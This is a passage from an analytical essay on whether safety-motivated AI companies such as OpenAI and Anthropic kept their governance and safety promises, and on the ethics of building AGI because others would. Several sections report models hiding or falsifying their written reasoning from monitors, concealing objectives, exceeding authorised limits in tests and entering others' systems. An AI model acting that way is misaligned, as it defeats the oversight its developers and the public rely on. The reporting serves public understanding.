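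Christiano replies that keeping AI bad at doing what people want, in order to slow it down, seems like opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones. That may hold taxes down, but everyone has to live with a worse system. The analogy works if AI will become powerful anyway, because refusing to work on alignment would then mainly make the powerful systems behave worse. But if buyers would turn away from unreliable AI, its bad behaviour would protect us by slowing development. Very capable models seem to sell even when they misbehave, which supports Christiano's view, although a company can't sell a model that is too dangerous to release. None of this affects Nielsen's point about recipes for ruin, which is an argument for spending more on defences such as controls on virus-making equipment. One can accept that argument without wanting chatbots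 to be less obedient.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They assume that AI systems will fail sooner or later, that more powerful systems will do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before then. If so, safety measures make the eventual disaster worse, just as good equipment makes a climber who is certain to fall do so from a greater height.

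The argument assumes that failure is certain, but it also works without that assumption. Suppose that without safety measures, an AI system would certainly fail early and kill a thousand people, while with them it would have some chance of failing late and killing eight billion. The measures then increase expected deaths if the chance of late failure is greater than about one in eight million. Few people who worry about AI would estimate the chance to be that low.

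A better reply is that after a disaster that killed a thousand people, developers would fix what had gone wrong and carry on, so the world might suffer the small disaster and still face the large one. Early failures help only if they persuade people to stop, or to look for a deeper solution than they otherwise would. Christiano considered a similar argument, that RLHF covers up problems that would otherwise force researchers to find real remedies. He thought it was far too optimistic about how people respond to superficial problems. In his experience they use whatever quick fix is available, and without RLHF they would have tried many others before looking for a real remedy.

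## Have they kept their promises and made rivals more careful?

Safety-motivated developers promised that their care would make up for any speed they added to AI development. Under the entry test, that care helps if the careful company wins or if other companies adopt its precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic both put promises in writing, so we can compare them with what the companies did.

### OpenAI's non-profit

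In 2015 OpenAI presented itself as a non-profit that had no need to make money for investors. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, which would get most of the money if AGI turned out to be extremely profitable.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have owned shares in it but lost control. Former employees and civic groups objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware looked into the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and abolished the caps on investors'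 returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors.

Altman said capped returns had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. By then, investors who disliked a cap could put their money into a competitor. But OpenAI's founders had said they wanted roughly that, a world with many AGI companies, because in 2015 they feared Google would build AGI alone.

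The attorneys general obtained some real concessions. The company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. However, nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the arrangement relies on directors to restrain a company they also run. No court has ruled on whether the change betrayed the founding purpose, because the jury in Musk's lawsuit found he had sued too late.

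### The week the board used its power

The non-profit's directors have used their control against the company's leadership once. On November 17, 2023, four of the six removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. One of the four was Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had co-written a month earlier, compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, and Altman had complained to her about it.

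After four directors fired Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back in five days, and three of those directors left the board. The employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman, and the directors had given them almost no explanation for firing him.

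The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's removal was a fight between safety and profit. A law firm reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not driven their decision. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever their motive, the directors had full legal authority to remove a chief executive, but they couldn't keep him out when the staff and the largest investor opposed them.

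### The promise to stop competing

During those five days, Reuters reported, the directors also asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and to merge Anthropic with OpenAI. He declined both. Those requests are the closest anyone has come to fulfilling a promise in OpenAI's April 2018 charter. OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

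OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival that is ahead of it is admirable, and close to what *Racing to the Precipice* recommends, since a merger removes a competitor. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on this promise. That is unsurprising, because the wording lets OpenAI decide whether the other project is careful enough and requires that project to be ahead. In a close race, where a merger would help most, each company can still believe that it will finish first. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, argues that the chief executives don't trust each other and that each thinks he is the one who will be careful. If so, none of them is likely to decide that a rival deserves his help.

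### A fifth of the computing power

When OpenAI announced its team on controlling superintelligence in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was less generous than it sounded because the promise didn't cover computing power OpenAI secured later. If its supply tripled every year, the promised amount would equal about 2% of the supply two years later.

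The team doesn't seem to have received even that. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. Both of the team's leaders resigned that month. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, and said that spreading the work across its research groups would serve the same goals.

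This promise is the easiest one here to judge. The company had to hand over a certain amount of a scarce resource that its product teams also wanted, and by these accounts it didn't. Judging that doesn't require interpreting a mission or predicting AGI.

### Who can overrule Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders had seen some of this up close and designed their company differently. In 2023 they described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority, so it kept that promise, though it took almost three years.

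The design changed again when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, keeps the trust's majority and adds one new share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Those votes include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei and would have to work through the directors it elects.

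More importantly, others can overrule the trust. In the 2023 version, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new version as letting the founders make such changes together with the employees, whose special shares carry votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On this reading, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff and chief executive overruled their board by threatening to leave.

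This usefully protects the company from investors who want faster profits, but it does little to protect the public from the founders' own mistakes, which the unilateralist's curse suggests are the ones to worry about. The people appointed so far are distinguished, but few are known for work on AI risk. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. The board's safety and risk committee consists of a drug company's chief executive and a former White House official. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

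### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined rising levels of danger, modelled on those for laboratories that handle germs, and required safeguards for each. Anthropic committed to pause training if its models reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

For a while the policy changed what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The same month, it narrowed the security standard for that level of safeguards to exclude some kinds of theft by insiders. A critic could say that Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

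The February 2026 rewrite went much further and removed the firm commitment to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now promises to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separately lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take.

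The company gave several reasons. Tests for dangerous abilities had turned out less clear than it had hoped, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a line. Governments had shown little interest in regulation. A company acting alone probably couldn't provide the security that the highest levels required. The last reason was Kaplan's, that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a purely self-interested leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic's old policy committed it to more care than that, and the new one commits it to roughly that much.

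Yet in the same week Anthropic kept its limits on military use. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A firm that cared only about revenue would have agreed to the military's terms. But the dispute was over how customers use a model, and keeping that limit didn't require Anthropic to stop building anything.

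### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its prospectus has more than 90 pages of risks, including the warning of existential risk that drew most of the headlines. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. So we can learn little from the length of the list, but more from some of its details.

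Anthropic admits that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Claude increasingly does the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes the company's admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safeguards. In 2023 the company promised to pause if this happened.

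The filing also gives some idea of what a pause would now cost. Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two or three years of these payments with no revenue. It could therefore easily afford to pause for a few months, but probably not for several years. Investors also have some influence even without votes, since Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

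On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned ten weeks earlier, spoke to them. Mowshowitz thinks self-improvement is the core of the business plan in the prospectus. In his reading, the company says it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

Some former allies have also turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. That description could fit even a careful company if it were the most likely to build superintelligence first, so the criticism is milder than it sounds. But Adler evidently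 doubts that Anthropic is much safer than whoever would otherwise build it first.

Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. It also repeated that it was seeking a race to the top, which is easier to test than the first claim.

### Did the precautions spread?

Safety frameworks are rules that companies publish on which safeguards they require for models with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first from a major developer in September 2023, and within two years most of its American rivals had one.

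| When | Companies that published a framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Anthropic, then OpenAI (December) | Britain asks leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish frameworks by the next one |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) | The next summit takes place in Paris |
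| August 2025 | xAI (final version) | EU duties for general-purpose AI begin to apply |
| January 2026 | | California begins to require frameworks from large frontier developers |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before they had to, and the frameworks resembled Anthropic's, so imitation probably explains much of what they did. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had developed the idea and was urging several companies to adopt it. Meta and xAI had shown little interest before they published theirs, when the deadline set in Seoul arrived. The pressure on the less willing companies came mainly from governments, though governments would have had less to ask for without an example to point to.

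System cards are reports on testing that accompany a new model. Researchers at Google proposed short "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI published long system cards for an image generator in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic adopted the practice and made its own cards longer. All three companies now publish them for major models, but less consistently when a release is urgent. In the spring of 2025, Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing its card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July but didn't publish a card until the following month.

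OpenAI and Anthropic both let METR, under its earlier name, examine models before release in early 2023. In August 2024 both agreed to testing by a US government institute, and a year later they tested each other's models and published the results. The most direct case of imitation came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and Altman pledged within days that OpenAI would do the same. This is a good example of what the race to the top is supposed to achieve, but Altman also had reasons of his own to agree, because incidents that summer had embarrassed both companies.

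None of these practices is very burdensome. Publishing a framework takes staff time, and a system card can serve as advertising. The most demanding part of Anthropic's policy was the commitment to pause, and no rival adopted it as a lasting restriction. A weaker idea did spread. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Each company had told its rivals that their carelessness might justify weakening its own safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic has since warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures and that its own approach may not make up for this.

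The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade AI companies. In December 2024 Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute had changed some of its criteria, so the grades aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the hope that the others would catch up with the leader. The exception is planning to keep superintelligence under control, for which no company got more than a D. These grades predate Anthropic's February rewrite and the incidents of 2026.

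The raters found that the companies' reporting and testing practices had converged, but that the companies had made almost no progress on the danger that led their founders to start them. In the entry test, that is a small reduction in r, too small to justify much acceleration.

### What they asked of lawmakers

A company can also make its rivals safer by supporting a law that binds them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they were careless. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. It didn't endorse the bill, but wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Musk, who by then owned a competitor, said California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

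Mowshowitz counts Anthropic among the bill's opponents, and Anthropic's demands did weaken the text. The company's final letter was still more favourable to the bill than anything from its larger rivals, though someone who took the company's warnings literally might have expected more enthusiasm.

The next bill, SB 53, was narrower. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead. Later that year, both companies spoke favourably of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, while asking for a single federal standard.

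SB 53 is the best evidence for the race to the top. Legislators could tell companies that they were only being asked to do what the leading ones already did, and the law now binds Meta and xAI. But each company decides how strict its own framework should be. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It required Anthropic to publish and explain the change, and Anthropic did. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million.

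### The times they stopped

Until the summer of 2026, nobody could point to a frontier company that had halted important work for safety's sake since Anthropic held back its first Claude. Incidents with the companies' own systems prompted most of what followed.

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause, covering training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of the month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits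 in internal tests.

Anthropic stopped having outsiders test its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Herbst writes that on October 9 the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught the behaviour in question. A spokesperson has since said the company delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

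These were real sacrifices, at least for OpenAI. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, while OpenAI was dealing with the latest incident, and by late October Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best model available. No one can say how much of that lead came from OpenAI's pauses, but Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI to catch up.

The pauses also show that a limited disaster can slow a race without any change in the law, which Tan's model didn't predict. But they were short. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) gives a price for GPT-6.2 Astra, the shelved model's successor, which was on public sale by November 25, less than two months after the shelving. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or it may have lowered its standards for release.

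A company with no fear of extinction might also have stopped after its models got into other people's systems, because it would have worried about prosecutors, lawsuits and customers. Anthropic originally promised in its policy to stop before anything went wrong, if a danger threshold had been crossed and the safeguards weren't ready. In 2026 both companies stopped only after something had gone wrong. Most technologies become safer that way, but these founders went into business saying that with AGI there might be no chance to recover from a failure.

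### Too dangerous to release

The next test may concern models that the public never sees. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. She cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

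Their complaint is partly technical. Researchers used to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out before it answered, but Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. Several employees also told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and others feared that the executives would choose profits over safety.

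The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Still, the account is consistent with what Anthropic had told its investors a month earlier about models concealing their behaviour. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Politicians reacted quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

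One proposal is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only what they produce, or weaker versions. This would stop criminals from misusing the best models, but it would not prevent a model from misbehaving while doing the company's own research. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders would also lose one of their few checks, because system cards and most outside testing are tied to releases. A developer could then appear more careful by holding back its products while it continued to race towards superintelligence in private.

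Parekh, playing devil's advocate, argues more hopefully that if governments won't slow the industry down, the employees' own alarm may be the next best way to do it. In 2023 the staff of an AI company showed how much power they have when they act together, though they used it to bring back the chief executive.

### Did values erode, or did they learn?

This record could mean that competition weakened the companies' values, or that the companies made promises in ignorance and sensibly revised them as they learned more.

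A company that learns as it goes should find that some precautions are pointless and that it needs new ones. The record contains both kinds of change. The companies tightened their rules after the incidents of 2026, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards in 2025 in response to its test results. But the companies weakened or dropped all the large structural promises (the cap on profits, the fifth of the computing power, the commitment to pause), each as it was becoming expensive to keep. Yudkowsky noticed the same pattern in people who revise their ethics.

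The reasons the companies gave are more informative than the direction of the changes. When Anthropic said that tests for dangerous abilities had proved hard to interpret, it was reporting something nobody could have known for certain in 2023. The point about rivals was easier to foresee, because a promise to pause is only needed when other companies might not pause. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI because they thought it was careless, so they can hardly have been surprised that other companies were racing.

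A defender can fairly reply that it was reasonable in 2023 to hope rivals would copy the pledge or governments would make it law, and that by 2026 Anthropic had learned neither would happen. If Anthropic alone had kept the pledge, it might have handed the lead to someone worse. Kaplan and his colleagues may well have believed this, and nothing in the record proves they were insincere. But if they were right, their strategy of a race to the top had failed for the one precaution that really slows a company down.

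A company's principles can erode without anyone becoming a worse person. Anthropic's founders may believe exactly what they believed in 2021, but the company has grown to more than 5,000 people, many of whom joined for other reasons. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Anthropic has warned shareholders that competitive pressure, senior departures and rapid growth could draw it away from its mission, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

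Competition seems to explain most of the weakened promises better than learning does, since the companies so often cited it themselves. Altman cited the number of AGI companies when he dropped the profit cap, and Kaplan cited rivals when Anthropic dropped its pledge. Learning explains some of the details, such as the move from fixed danger levels towards regular reports. By refusing the military contract, Anthropic's leaders showed that they will still accept a heavy loss over a limit they care about, but so far they haven't accepted one that would leave them behind in the race for more than a few weeks.

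## Is it wrong to build what you fear because someone else would?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Jared Kaplan said it wouldn't help anyone if only Anthropic stopped. Even if he was right, many people would doubt that this makes it acceptable to build something that might kill everyone. Philosophers have argued about such doubts for half a century, often using the example of a fictional chemist called George.

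### George and the weapons laboratory

George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't take the job because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on chemical warfare either, but he points out that the research will continue without George. If George refuses, he says, the job will go to someone without scruples, who will probably push the research harder than George would.

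In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams asks whether George should take a job in weapons research. A utilitarian would tell him to take it, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly than if someone else took the job. In a companion case, a captain in a South American town is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a foreign visitor, shoots the other one. A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot.

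Williams doesn't insist that these answers are wrong, but he objects to utilitarians finding them obvious. He thinks they do so because they ignore the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls the view he rejects "negative responsibility", which makes people answerable for what others do as well. Williams also thinks utilitarianism makes integrity unintelligible, because George would have to treat his opposition to chemical warfare, which may be among his deepest convictions, as one more feeling to weigh against everybody else's.

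A safety-motivated founder resembles George in thinking the work is dangerous and expecting someone less scrupulous to do it otherwise. But George would be filling a job that already exists. If he accepts, the zealous chemist has to go elsewhere, and there is still one laboratory. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company, OpenAI carried on, so there were two companies. George's choice would match theirs if he turned down the job and opened a second weapons laboratory, promising to run it more carefully, and even a utilitarian would need further reasons to approve of that.

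George also does good by working slowly. A safety-motivated developer that worked slowly would fall behind and lose the influence it wanted, so it has to push the research about as hard as its rivals do. An engineer who joins an existing company is closer to George, since someone else would often take the post. But if good researchers are scarce, joining may give the company a researcher it would not otherwise have had.

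Williams's point about integrity applies less to founders than to George, who would be betraying a conviction. A founder can say that preventing a catastrophe is his deepest conviction and that he is acting on it. The point about responsibility still applies. If a company's AGI killed people, the company would have killed them, and for Williams that matters even if a rival's AGI would have killed just as many.

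### When replacement is a good excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He begins with a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else would do the work if he didn't. A hired killer could make the same excuse, and few people would take it seriously from him, but it is hard to refute if only consequences matter.

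Glover separates this from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to count. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, each with a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit goes home believing he has done no harm, but the villagers go hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

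Each person's share of responsibility can be large when the harm is extinction. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 for each employee if they share the responsibility equally. If the company instead lowers the risk by one point, each employee's share is 16,000 expected lives saved. Either way, employees can't dismiss the question by saying that their own part is tiny.

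The principle doesn't defeat the replacement argument, though. If another bandit is waiting to take the same beans, the villagers still go without lunch when the first bandit stays home. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, Glover accepts that an act which really makes no difference isn't wrong. He thinks people are too quick to conclude that an act makes no difference because they ignore its side effects.

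A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something useful to do instead, which his replacement might never have done. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he takes the job, and worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, he has to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts he could keep the habit from spreading to the rest of his life.

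Most of these effects are stronger for the founder of an AGI company than for George. Williams thought George was too obscure for his example to influence anyone. OpenAI's founders, however, cited DeepMind as a reason to start their company, and Anthropic's cited OpenAI. Glover calls a side effect that reinforces itself a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, each sale frightens more people into selling. A new AGI company can likewise give the next founder a reason to start another.

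Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects may be justified in taking the weapons job. A few junior employees of AI companies may be in a similar position, though most could probably find other work.

A common reply to the replacement argument is to ask what would happen if everyone acted on it. Glover rejects this test because a country that disarmed because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed. The world might well be safer if every AI company stopped, but it doesn't follow that one company should stop alone.

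Some philosophers think Glover asks the wrong question. Katz, writing about consumers who buy from companies that do wrong, argues that people can help to cause a harm even if it would have happened without them. On this view, if a company's AGI killed everyone, the company would not be excused because a rival was going to build AGI the following year.

Glover suspects that people who refuse to take part whatever the consequences care too much about keeping their own hands clean, and that others suffer for it. He could admire Jim for being simply unable to shoot a prisoner. He would think much less of him if Jim explained that he had read an article by Williams and was preserving his integrity, even though nineteen people would die as a result. Glover also warns against confusing our judgement of a person with our judgement of their decision. So we can admire Coxon for leaving Anthropic,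 or Hubinger for saying publicly how great he thinks the danger is, without knowing which of them made the better choice about working there.

### A risk that nobody agreed to

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine taking a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

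Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. Nobody knows the probability of disaster in Altman's case, the stakes are far greater, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back. The greater stakes support that conclusion less clearly than he suggests, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than saving five minutes. GPT-5 came out that month without causing a catastrophe, but that proves little, since the taxi would usually land safely too.

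The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström won't name his own figure, but he warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

Doctors normally need each patient's informed consent. Häggström concedes that this rule can't govern a technology that affects everyone, because it would give each of eight billion people a veto and stop almost any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That demand is more reasonable, but nobody has met it. Even if an American election did, most of the people at risk couldn't vote in it.

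The builders can reply that not building AGI also exposes people to risks they never chose. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly because many other things threaten humanity, and AI might protect us from them. A safety-motivated developer can add that rivals are already risking everyone's lives. Suppose the taxi driver has decided to jump whatever his passengers say, and one of them, a better driver, grabs the wheel and halves the chance of a crash. She hasn't asked for the other passengers' consent either, but they have little reason to complain.

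The comparison to a passenger who takes the wheel from a dangerous driver is a good defense if the developer lowers the total risk. But founding a company doesn't stop existing developers, who may speed up in response. The passenger also had only seconds to act, while founders have had years in which to ask the public. And the people who judge that the company lowers the risk are usually its owners.

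The reply also depends on whether exposing people to a danger is worse than knowingly leaving them exposed to it. Glover doubts that it is. If he is right, a careful developer who stays out of the race and lets a reckless one win needs as strong a justification as one who enters. If Williams is right, a developer needs a stronger justification for the risk it creates than for the risk it fails to prevent.

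Häggström says "someone else will" may explain what the companies do but doesn't excuse it. He compares a company that combines this thinking with short-term commercial motives to someone who always betrays the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. That is a fair criticism of a company motivated by profit, but it doesn't answer a founder who sincerely believes her company will make the outcome safer, a motive Häggström lists separately.

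### Plans with many steps

That founder's belief depends on five others: that her rivals will build AGI anyway, that she is more careful than they are, that her company will catch up with them, that it will do so without making them hurry much, and that it will stay careful once it has investors. If each has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If one is false, the world may have another AGI company without any benefit from it.

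Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* gives a general reason to distrust plans like this. She argues that people who try to improve something as complicated as a society by calculating consequences often can't predict whether they will help or do harm. Political assassinations have unexpected effects, for example, and price controls usually backfire. But she can count on having tea if she buys it. She thinks this is because people long ago worked out property rules that keep her plans for the tea from conflicting with anyone else's. She compares ethical rules to the standard patterns programmers use to keep large programs understandable.

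Her example of an organisation that stays true to its purpose is a postal service. Everyone can see what it is for and whether the letters arrive, so managers can't easily fool themselves or anyone else. By contrast, employees of an AGI company founded to lower existential risk can see whether a model sells, but not whether their work has made extinction less likely.

Salamon's rules are tools that people can redesign, unlike Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions, which are supposed to hold even when breaking them seems right. In her example, the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving popularised the "designated driver", which let people oppose drunk driving and still get home. She calls an idea that reconciles two good rules a bridging heuristic, and she thinks AI badly needs some. Many people hesitate to support her rule against letting companies build things that may well kill everyone,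 because they fear governments would use it to seize control of technology.

She thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss that fear on the grounds that survival matters more. Doing so would turn people who hate tyranny against AI safety, and could give people who want power a respectable excuse for taking it. Her warning about backfiring therefore applies to campaigns to stop AGI as well as to companies that build it.

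Salamon offers examples rather than a count, and some long plans do succeed. One reader doubted that better ethical rules would help much, because people agreed to act on cigarettes and leaded petrol only after enormous and visible damage. If AI is similar, the outlook is bleak, because extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

### The bomb that Germany didn't build

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, is the closest historical test of building something out of fear that an enemy will build it first. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Joseph Rotblat (1985) explains why he joined the project and later left. He writes that he had persuaded himself the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and that he never expected the Allies to use theirs, even against the Germans.

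Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 and was soon unhappy. In an interview described by the online archive Digital Commonwealth, he recalled realising that stopping Hitler might not have been the project's real aim. By his own account, quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he already suspected that his presence wasn't justified, but he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their own bomb project long before, and he resigned. Officials produced a thick file accusing him of being a spy and told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving.

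In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Nearly everyone else stayed, even though the fear of a German bomb that had brought many of them there was gone. Many were eager to finish work they had given so much to, and some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan.

OpenAI's founders were afraid that Google would have AGI to itself. That fear has largely lapsed because several companies now compete at the frontier, yet OpenAI is still building. It can reply that a careless rival might still finish first, but that is true of almost any race until somebody wins.

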